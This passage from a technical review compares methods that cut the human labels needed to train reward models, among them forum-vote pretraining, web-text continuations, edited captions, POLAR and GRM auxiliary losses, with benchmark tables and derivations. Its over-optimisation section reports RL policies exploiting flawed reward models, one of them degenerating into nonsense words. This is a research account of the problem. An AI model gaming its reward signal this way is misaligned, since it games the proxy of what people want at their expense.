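Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called this stage preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They took comparisons from public forums such as StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their company, Anthropic, used the stage again in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *WorldPM* that the pretraining made small sets of human comparisons more useful. However, the early tests used only about 5,000 human comparisons and measured accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind, so they could not show whether the benefit carried over to unfamiliar prompts.

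Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. To choose a forum, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%. Much of what the model learned therefore carried over well beyond mathematics.

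The full run used 15 million StackExchange pairs (about 30 billion tokens) and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests with planted flaws, such as inserted factual errors or well-written but irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily at every model size. On tests with checkable answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or rose.

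Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of this last result to style. Very early in training, the reward model ordered 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. The second figure then rose slowly while the first stayed steady. As training went on, the answers the reward model picked in best-of-256 selection became shorter, which lowered its results with judges who favour long answers.

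They then fine-tuned the models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The table shows average accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model, corrected for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning data | Eight tests with checkable answers | Three tests with planted flaws | Votes by chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 69.7 → 74.9 | 83.0 → 86.4 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
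| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 72.2 → 75.5 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 78.1 → 79.0 | 85.9 → 85.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The forum stage helped more when there were fewer labels. Models trained with it and 7,000 comparisons beat models trained without it on 100,000 comparisons in all three test groups, scoring 74.9 against 72.2 on checkable answers, 86.4 against 84.0 on planted flaws and 66.7 against 65.1 on users' votes. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, since trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2 and a language model labelled UltraFeedback. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6 points on checkable answers, less than the 72-billion-parameter model with the two smaller datasets but more with RLHFlow. Some of the improvement may come from training on 30 billion tokens of technical answers, regardless of their votes.

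The forum stage also improved policies trained against the reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on their own preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy against each. The forum stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding test and from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard, a public test of difficult requests.

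StackExchange votes mostly record whether a technical answer is correct and to the point, though early answers also have longer to collect votes. The votes reveal little about when to refuse a dangerous request or how to comfort someone, and the forum stage had no consistent effect on the 72-billion-parameter model's safety results. The forum stage is therefore likely to help less when a project's human labels mainly concern such matters.

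### True and false continuations of web text

Forum votes still come from people. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did without human judgements altogether and built comparisons from ordinary web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each one into a 512-token prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a 1,024-token continuation. For each prefix in a batch of B passages, its own continuation is the chosen response and the other B − 1 continuations are all rejected responses. If r(i, j) is the score of continuation j after prefix i, the loss for prefix i is

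L_i = −[1/(B − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} ln σ(r(i, i) − r(i, j)).

Training minimises the average of L_i over the batch, plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The whole run used only 11 million tokens of text, or about 7,000 passages, but it takes more computation than that suggests because the network has to score every prefix in the batch with every continuation.

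A short calculation shows what this loss rewards. Suppose that one of two continuations, y and z, truly follows the prefix x and the other comes from a random passage. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y is the true one is

p(y|x)p(z) / [p(y|x)p(z) + p(z|x)p(y)] = σ(s(y) − s(z)), where s(y) = ln[p(y|x)/p(y)].

This has the Bradley–Terry form, so the ideal score is s, up to a constant. It measures how much more likely a continuation becomes once the prefix is known. If a prefix raises a continuation's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the score is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A correct solution and a common wrong one may both become a thousand times more likely after the question, and would then score the same. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result and point out the same weakness in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

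Even so, the training improved scores on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains for Llama 3.2 3B, in percentage points.

| Setting | Average | Mathematics | Safety | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | +1.0 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| Batch of 16 | +6.7 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 32 | +7.7 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 |
| Splits only between sentences | +0.8 | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 |

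Larger batches supply more rejected continuations for each prefix, which helped most on mathematics. Splitting the text only at sentence boundaries removed nearly all of the average gain. Fan and colleagues explain that their sentence-splitting procedure discarded many passages, so those left in a batch tended to come from unrelated pages and were easy to tell apart. When splits could fall anywhere, a batch often held neighbouring passages from the same page, and the network had to distinguish passages by finer differences. A less carefully filtered collection of mathematical pages gave an average gain of 5.3 points instead of 7.7.

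These figures make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the baseline is the same backbone with a randomly initialised head, which scores about as well as guessing. Over five seeds, such heads averaged 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 30%, so the choice of seed alone can shift the baseline by several points. Second, the gains are measured at the best point of each run. In the last row of the table, the average gain is smaller than the gain in any single area, which is possible only because the columns peaked at different times.

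Absolute scores give a better sense of what the text contributed. After training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 and the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B scored 57.0. Malik and colleagues trained the same Qwen backbone on about 350,000 labelled comparisons and got 73.3. Training on the text does not account for all of the 57.0, since instruction-tuned backbones score higher than base models even with a random head.

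Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen reward model to train policies by reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama policy solved 26.8% of competition mathematics problems before this training and 42.0% afterwards. With the untrained random head as the reward, the policy reached 39.9%, so the web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. The difference was also small on easier school mathematics, where the policy scored 81.2% with the random head and 82.3% with the trained reward model. With a reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family, trained on curated comparisons, the policy reached 43.9% on the competition problems.

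The signal measures whether a text belongs after its prefix. This overlaps with human preference where quality means staying on topic and following an argument, as in a mathematical derivation. The two diverge wherever people write badly, because the errors, rudeness and dangerous advice on a web page all count as chosen responses. Human labels could correct this, but Fan and colleagues left combining the signal with human supervision to future work. Their results therefore show that a scorer can learn something from web text, but not how many fewer human comparisons it would need.

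### Edited captions and a frozen backbone

Li and colleagues adapted the web-text method to models that take both images and text. Their reward model scores a response to an image and a prompt. They created rejected responses by editing the chosen ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. For example, an edit might change a red fence in a caption to a blue one. The two versions have the same author, style and length, and differ in one fact about the image.

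The positive examples are captions that people wrote for web images, and most of the rejected responses are edited versions of these captions. In the main set of 15,000 pairs, about two-thirds of the edits replace words for colour, number, size or position. Others attach the end of a different caption, or reorder the sentences and drop some. In 8% of pairs, the rejected response is the caption of another image. Generating the pairs requires no model, and a single processor core can produce 22,000 of them in ten seconds.

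Li and colleagues freeze the backbone, Qwen3-VL, which they use in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They average the hidden states of one intermediate layer over the tokens of the response to get a vector h, then compute the score w · h. They train only the weights w, which are 2,048 numbers for the smallest backbone. The loss compares every chosen response in a small batch with every rejected one.

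The choice of layer mattered more than any training setting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reading the sixth layer from the top instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a set of human-judged response pairs. Across all its categories, the gain was 2.8 points. The best layer was the fourth from the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and the twelfth in the two largest. One likely reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word, so information about the whole response is easier to read lower down. Trying 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings made almost no difference. Li and colleagues chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so the method needs some labelled data, although none of it is used to train the weights.

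With the largest backbone, the linear head scored 72.4% on a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a much older model. The two were level on Multimodal RewardBench. On a third benchmark, the same backbone scored 64.6% when it wrote out its judgements and 59.9% with the linear head. The head is faster because it needs one pass over each response and generates no text.

Li and colleagues also compared edited captions with RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs labelled by AI. With 15,000 pairs and a frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone, heads trained on edited captions reached about 58% accuracy on the five categories, against 54.4% for RLAIF-V. The edited captions were longer, with more than twice as many tokens in total. Training the entire network on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%, higher than any head trained on edited captions at that size. Edited captions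 are therefore a good way to train a small head, but they do not replace curated comparisons when a project can train the backbone.

#### Two heads with the same benchmark score

With a frozen backbone, the effect of the training pairs on the reward is easy to derive. Let d be the vector h of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that P = σ(w · d). Suppose that training minimises the average of −ln P plus a penalty (λ/2)|w|² on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

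w = (1/λ) · average of (1 − P)d.

The weights are thus an average of the difference vectors, in which the pairs the head still gets wrong count most. If the edits change colours but never numbers, few of these vectors will point along the features that encode counting, and the head will put little weight on those features. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used follows this formula only approximately, so they tested the idea by experiment.

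One head trained on the quarter of the edited captions that lowered the CLIP score most, and another on the quarter that lowered it least. CLIP is a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The two heads effectively tied across the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench pairs that test for hallucination (describing things absent from the image), the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. On reasoning, the first did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%. A project that chose between the heads by overall benchmark score would have missed these differences.

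Length produced an even larger difference. On a category of safety and bias questions where length predicts the right answer, heads trained on the same kinds of edits scored 99.8% with the 2-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7% with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller backbone, the scores the head gave responses fell with length (a correlation of −0.57), while with the larger one they rose (+0.44). Most of the edits leave length unchanged, so the training pairs gave the head little information about how to treat it.

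Edited captions are a good test of whether a response gets single facts right, but they don't measure tone or usefulness, and the loss treats trivial and serious errors alike. Using the heads to select among a policy's captions did not make hallucinations less common. Li and colleagues then retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. In best-of-16 selection, this head reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 points, although its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of earlier heads. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the result applies to absent objects, not to accuracy in general.

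### Learning to write both responses

An unlabelled stage can also use responses that have not been ranked. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative reward model that receives a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". In the first stage, the model learns to generate both responses, y_a and y_b, from the prompt x alone by minimising −ln π(y_a, y_b | x). In the second, it learns from labelled comparisons to output the letter of the better response, with label smoothing. The first stage resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the model produces two varied answers instead of one good one. This trains it to represent responses side by side, which the second stage requires.

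In their main experiment, Wang, Gan and colleagues used 400,000 comparisons and ignored the labels in the first stage. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% on RewardBench after the second stage alone, 80.7% with label smoothing added, and 85.1% with both stages. Another test, more relevant to scarce labels, used 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries and varied the 100,000 unlabelled pairs that the model trained on first.

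| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, without any summaries | 67.4% |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Response pairs from the target task were the most useful, and a language model can easily write them. The baseline scored 56.5%, only slightly better than guessing, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. In another experiment, a reward model trained on 3,000 summary comparisons scored 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of one trained on all 92,000. The model trained on the smaller set had already been through both stages, including the general labelled comparisons, so the method reduces the labels needed for a new task but not the total number of labels.

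In the first stage of *GRAM*, the model learns only what responses to a prompt tend to look like. Poor responses count as much as good ones, so this stage cannot teach a wrong ranking the way votes can. However, the model must then learn what people prefer entirely from the labels.

### Recognising responses from the same model

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used the identity of the model that wrote a response as the cheap signal. Their method, POLAR, starts with one prompt and two different language models. The first model writes two responses, a₁ and a₂, and the second writes one, b. The reward model takes a₁ as a reference and learns to score a₂ above b, with the loss

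−ln σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b)).

The idea comes from the formula for the implicit reward, which defines a reward by the difference between a starting policy and an ideal one. If a network can measure how far a response is from those of a desired policy, developers can reward responses that are closer. Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens of training text with 184 models, including 78 intermediate versions of one model. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter reward model took 175 hours on 912 GPUs.

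For the second stage, people ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second above the third. Training took about half an hour on 16 processors. The human dataset is small compared with the tens of millions of comparisons used to train some rival reward models, but larger than most datasets considered small.

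Dou and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of the reference by training policies with PPO against three versions of the reward model. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.5 over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human labels and a reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| POLAR pretraining, human labels and a reference | 62.6 | 63.2 |

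Pretraining added 3.1 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger, and the reference added between 1 and 2. Pretraining achieved little without the human labels. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model correctly predicted 66.3% of human preferences, about the same as an off-the-shelf measure of text similarity (65.5%). Fine-tuning raised this to 74.0%.

One example in the work shows that closeness to a reference can differ from quality. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer giving the correct count, 3. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored an exact copy of the reference at 0.69 and a reworded correct answer at −1.34. It scored a correct answer that spelled out the word and counted the letters at −6.48, much nearer to the score for a wrong one-sentence answer, −9.52, than to the score for the reference.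 Most people would accept all three correct answers, and some would prefer the one with the working.

Needing a reference is also a drawback during policy training, because every prompt must have one. Dou and colleagues took theirs from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so their policies partly learned to resemble those models. But imitation alone does not explain the gains, because supervised fine-tuning on the same references left the policy at 56.4, no better than where it started.

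### Starting from ratings

Some projects already have human ratings of single responses, and they can train the reward model on these before training it on comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds comparisons to a dataset of rated responses, and trains a reward model first on the ratings and then on the comparisons. The usual loss for ratings is the squared error (r − t)², where r is the model's score and t is the annotator's rating.

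If one response is rated 4 and another 3, a model that fits the ratings starts comparison training with a score gap of 1. It therefore gives the higher-rated response a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, of being preferred, and its loss is 0.31 if that response is preferred. A random head with no gap would start at a loss of 0.69. The comparisons then matter most where ratings are too coarse to distinguish responses. If both responses are rated 3, squared error pulls their scores together, but a comparison can still separate them.

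Ratings also contain information that comparisons lack. A 4 is meant to be better than a 3 on any prompt, so ratings fix the per-prompt constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. Ratings can differ from preferences because annotators use the scale differently, and one annotator may give a 3 to a response that another would give a 4. Rating responses also takes human time, so this approach saves labels only when the ratings already exist.

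### Starting weights from other tasks

In robotics, comparisons that need no human labels can come from earlier tasks. If a simulated arm has already learned to open a drawer and press a button, the reward functions for those tasks are known, and a program can use them to label any number of clip pairs. Only a person can judge clips of the new task, but it may have much in common with the old ones. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used earlier tasks to find starting weights from which a reward model adapts to a new task after few human comparisons.

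Meta-learning trains the initial weights θ to do well after a small amount of further training, whereas ordinary pretraining trains them to do well on all the earlier tasks at once. In the standard version, each task i has a loss L_i, and one training step of size α gives θ_i = θ − α∇L_i(θ). Meta-learning minimises the sum of the losses L_i(θ_i) with respect to θ.

Ordinary pretraining and meta-learning can lead to very different starting points. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two earlier tasks have losses 4.5(w − 1)² and 0.5w², so their ideal weights are 1 and 0. Ordinary pretraining minimises the sum of the losses and arrives at w = 0.9, because the first loss is steeper. One gradient step of size 0.1 from there gives 0.99 on the first task but 0.81 on the second, still far from 0. Meta-learning minimises the sum of the losses after that step. It arrives at w = 0.1, because one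 step removes most of the error on the steeper task. The step then gives 0.91 on the first task and 0.09 on the second, both within 0.09 of the ideal weight.

The labels from earlier tasks reflect what those tasks rewarded, such as the distance between a gripper and a handle, so they are a good guide when the new task is similar. If the person cares about something that no earlier reward function included, such as moving gently near people, the starting weights may be far from the right ones, and a handful of comparisons may not be enough to correct them.

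## Auxiliary losses that train or preserve the network's internal features

Training on human comparisons can degrade good starting weights, because it preserves only what helps to order the labelled pairs. An auxiliary loss counters this by training the network on a second task at the same time, usually one that needs no further labels. This task is generating text for language models and predicting what happens next for simulated robots.

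### Why comparisons alone give the backbone little guidance

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so 5,000 comparisons provide at most 5,000 bits for adjusting billions of weights. With a linear head r = v · h, every comparison also pushes the final hidden states h either along v or directly against it, whatever the responses are about, even if the network has 2,048 features.

Text prediction gives a more varied signal. A language model has an output vector u_k for each token k in its vocabulary and gives that token a probability p_k proportional to exp(u_k · h). If the next token is t, the gradient of the loss −ln p_t with respect to h is

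Σ_k p_k u_k − u_t,

which points in a different direction for different tokens. A response of 200 tokens supplies 200 such signals, so the chosen responses in 5,000 comparisons supply a million. They contain no information about what people prefer, but they help to maintain features that the reward head can use.

In the earlier example of accuracy and clarity, the network undervalued clarity because it fitted its training data with a head weight v of 0.79 and an accuracy feature b₁ of 1.27, when both should have been 1. A second task that requires b₁ to be 1 can correct this by adding a penalty μ(b₁ − 1)² to the loss. The total loss is then zero only when b₁ and v are both 1, so for any positive μ, training ends there and the network scores clarity correctly. Real text prediction is a less exact guide, because the features that predict words overlap only partly with those that matter for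 judging an answer.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues applied this idea to reward models in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM, unrelated to *GRAM*) keeps the language model's original output layer and adds a reward head beside it. Both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

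L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_text is a text-generation loss and α is a small weight, 0.01 by default. The text comes from the comparisons themselves, so the method needs no extra data.

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text. The first is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which puts the implicit reward β ln[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the unknown constant for each prompt cancels:

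L_DPO = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c|x)/ρ(y_c|x)] − β ln[π(y_r|x)/ρ(y_r|x)]).

Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, π the language model being trained and ρ the original. Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the original model. The second version leaves out ρ, which saves the memory that a copy of the original model would take:

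L_noref = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c|x)/π(y_r|x)]).

The third version uses only the chosen response and resembles supervised fine-tuning:

L_SFT = −ln σ(β ln π(y_c|x)).

The usual SFT loss is −ln π(y_c|x). With β = 0.1, the setting in all three versions, the sigmoid in L_SFT has little effect, and for any response of ordinary length L_SFT and its gradient are about a tenth of those of the usual loss. For example, if a 200-token response has a log-probability of −300, the usual loss is 300 and L_SFT is −ln σ(−30), or almost exactly 30. Yang and colleagues chose this form so that one value of α would suit all three versions. When they switched to the usual loss, it worked well with α = 0.001, a tenth of the default, as expected from this scaling.

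### The adversarial argument and where the method leaves it

The text losses have a theoretical motivation as well. Yang and colleagues started from a reward model that must fit the comparisons while an adversarial policy looks for responses with undeservedly high scores:

minimise L_reward + γ max_π {E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖ρ)}.

The adversary's best policy, π*, is the one given earlier for a KL-penalised reward, and its payoff is the average of β ln Z(x). Rearranging the formula for π* gives

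β ln Z(x) = r(x, y) − β ln[π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

for any response y, including the chosen one. If the scores are centred so that chosen responses average zero, the first term on the right disappears from the average. Since ρ does not depend on the reward model, the part that training can change is −β ln π*(y_c|x), which is an SFT loss. The DPO loss comes from rewriting part of L_reward in terms of π*.

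The reward model completely determines π* in the derivation, but in the practical method the language-model head has its own weights and shares only the hidden states with the reward head. Reducing the text loss therefore does not necessarily reduce the adversary's payoff. Following the derivation more closely would require Z(x), a sum over every possible response. Yang and colleagues left Z out and added a loss that favours high scores for chosen responses, but this brought no consistent improvement with 40,000 comparisons.

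Another of their experiments suggests that preserving the features matters more than the adversarial effect. They computed the text loss on general web pages, books and scientific papers instead of on the chosen responses. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 70.3% to 74.5%, about half the gain from using the chosen responses. With 400,000 comparisons, general text gave nearly as much gain as the chosen responses. General text contains no preferred answers, so the adversarial argument does not explain why it helps.

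### Accuracy with few and many comparisons

For their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution datasets, HHH-Alignment and human judgements of chatbot answers to MT-Bench questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

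| Method | 40,000: same collection | HHH | MT-Bench | 400,000: same collection | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Margin loss | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
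| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 40,000 comparisons, the SFT version gained 2.7 points on the same collection and 8.4 on HHH-Alignment, compared with 1.1 and 6.4 with 400,000. On both out-of-distribution tests, GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons beat ordinary training on 400,000. The three versions performed about equally well with plenty of data, but the SFT version was clearly the best with less, and it also needs the least compute. Margin loss and label smoothing, which change how the reward loss treats the gap between scores, helped on some tests and hurt on others.

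HHH-Alignment has only about 200 comparisons, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. GRM gained 6 to 9 points on this benchmark at every data size, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the gain, but every run was scored on the same small test set. GRM also had a larger reward head than the other methods, with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The larger head does not account for the gain, since setting α to 0, which removes the auxiliary loss, lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

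A smaller experiment with 8,000 comparisons tested directly whether ordinary training damages the backbone.

| Method, 8,000 comparisons | Same collection | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

Ordinary training beat the frozen backbone on familiar data but scored 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment. This gap is expected if a random head distorts the pretrained features, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence for that effect in reward models. There was no such gap on MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons, ordinary training did better on all three tests, so the distortion seems to matter mainly when labels are very scarce.

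On RewardBench, GRM helped most with a bigger backbone and less data. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the backbone and 40,000 comparisons, GRM with a linear head averaged 78.3, compared with 68.2 for ordinary training. With 400,000 comparisons, the scores were 79.5 and 76.3. About three-fifths of the 10-point gain with 40,000 came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But label smoothing alone raised accuracy in that category to 79.7% and margin loss lowered it to 43.6%, so the size of the gain there may be weak evidence about reasoning in general.

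The largest experiment updated every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 700,000 comparisons. GRM scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same backbone and data, so the method can help even when labels are plentiful.

### Optimising a policy against the reward model

To test whether better accuracy reduced over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues had a gold reward model relabel 20,000 comparisons and trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on them. They then sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score of the selected responses rose by about 1.5 under GRM. Under ordinary training it rose by only about 0.5, and stopped improving or fell at the largest sample sizes.

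The difference was clearer with PPO, run without a KL penalty. Gold scores soon fell for policies trained against the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. One policy, trained on the minimum score of an ensemble, answered a question about flying a kite by repeating nonsense words. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts from policies trained with GRM and with ordinary reward models. With the 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the GRM policy's answer 68 times and the other policy's 27 times. With the larger reward models, the counts were 73 and 21. Reward models trained with label smoothing did badly in these tests, although their benchmark accuracy was close to that of ordinary reward models.

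Yang and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Most other methods then over-optimised sooner, while GRM's gold score rose above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. Random flips are probably easier to handle than real labelling errors, which tend to occur on the same kinds of answer and can train the network to make a consistent mistake.

The gold standard in these experiments was a model built on Mistral 7B and trained on all of Unified-Feedback. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same backbone share some errors, so a method that preserves Mistral's features may agree with a Mistral-based judge partly because they share errors. Shared errors cannot fully explain GRM's results, because it also did well with Gemma backbones and when GPT-4o was the judge. No people judged the policies, and none of the reward models had more than 10 billion parameters.

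### Later comparisons

Several later papers include GRM as a baseline, but their results are not all independent of those Yang and colleagues reported. *APLOT* (2025) takes its baseline figures for 40,000 comparisons from Yang and colleagues. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the results for ordinary training are identical to theirs, but GRM gains 4.8 points on HHH-Alignment, compared with 8.4 in their paper.

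Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They also trained on Gemma 2 2B, the successor to Gemma 2B.

| Gemma 2 2B | Same collection | HHH | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, ordinary training | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| 40,000, GRM with SFT | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
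| 400,000, ordinary training | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| 400,000, GRM with SFT | 78.9 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

GRM still helped, but with 40,000 comparisons its gain on HHH-Alignment was 1.3 points, far below the original 8.4. On the first three tests, it gained more with 400,000 comparisons than with 40,000, the reverse of the original pattern. Changing the backbone had a larger effect than adding the loss. The newer Gemma reached 84.2% on HHH-Alignment with ordinary training and 40,000 comparisons, while the older one reached 79.8% with GRM and 400,000. The newer model's features may be more robust, so there is less need for an auxiliary loss to preserve them.

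Duan and colleagues also found no benefit from GRM on RM-Bench with the older Gemma and 40,000 comparisons. GRM scored 57.1% and ordinary training 57.3%. On the hardest pairs, where the wrong response is longer and better formatted, they scored 32.0% and 33.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Preserving the backbone's features evidently did not stop the reward head from relying on length and formatting.

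Their own method instead converts the hidden state into non-negative factors, scores a response by their weighted sum, and adds a KL penalty that pushes most factors and weights towards zero. With the older Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, it reached 74.2% on the same collection and 83.6% on HHH-Alignment. Adding GRM's text loss did not improve either score, giving 74.1% and 82.4%.

### Policy losses as extra supervision

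GRM adds the text loss mainly to protect the features. *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design to teach the features more about preference. Its network also has two output layers, and its loss is L_reward + 0.2 L_DPO, which gives DPO 20 times the weight it has in GRM. Liu and colleagues argue that one score for a whole response gives the hidden states too little guidance, whereas DPO depends on the probability of every token.

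They trained three backbones separately on five datasets of 8,722 to 47,625 comparisons and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the averages.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | DPO alone | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

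Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral models with a learning rate three times higher for HAF-RM than for ordinary training, which may account for part of the gain. The Phi-2 runs all used the same rate, so they are the fairer test. With HAF-RM, Phi-2 gained 12.1 points on one set of comparisons about helpfulness and 8.0 on one about safety, but did not improve on votes by chatbot users.

Most of HAF-RM's benefit was on data similar to its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained Phi-2 on one dataset and tested it on others about the same subject, HAF-RM gained an average of 1.6 points, and it gained an average of 1.7 on related parts of RewardBench. DPO alone did much worse in these tests, often scoring close to chance. Token probabilities depend heavily on style and length, so they make poor scores for unfamiliar responses, but training them can still improve the features that a separate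 reward head uses.

In best-of-n selection from four responses with Phi-2, HAF-RM picked the response that a GPT model ranked highest in 33.8% of cases, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training and 25% for random choice. With the instruction-tuned Mistral and eight responses, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 12.5%. The gains are small, and neither reward model was good at finding the best response.

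Adding a text loss to a scoring network predates both methods. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained networks to check solutions to school mathematics problems and found that the networks checked better when they also learned to predict the solutions' text. The labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, which a program can determine, so the experiment did not address scarce human judgements. GRM applied a similar idea to comparisons and showed that it could help more on unfamiliar than on familiar data.

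### Predicting the next state in control tasks

Reward models for simulated robots usually start from random weights, so they have no pretrained features to preserve. However, an agent produces hundreds of thousands of unlabelled steps while learning a task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues used these steps to train the reward model's features in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024). They first described the method, called REED ("rewards encoding environment dynamics"), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

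An ordinary reward model for control scores each step from the robot's current state and action, without any information about what the action leads to, though people probably judge clips by outcomes. REED encodes the state and action separately and combines them into one vector, z. A simple layer predicts the encoding of the next state from z, and a linear reward head computes the score from z. Two actions with similar outcomes should therefore get similar vectors, so a label on one also affects the score of the other.

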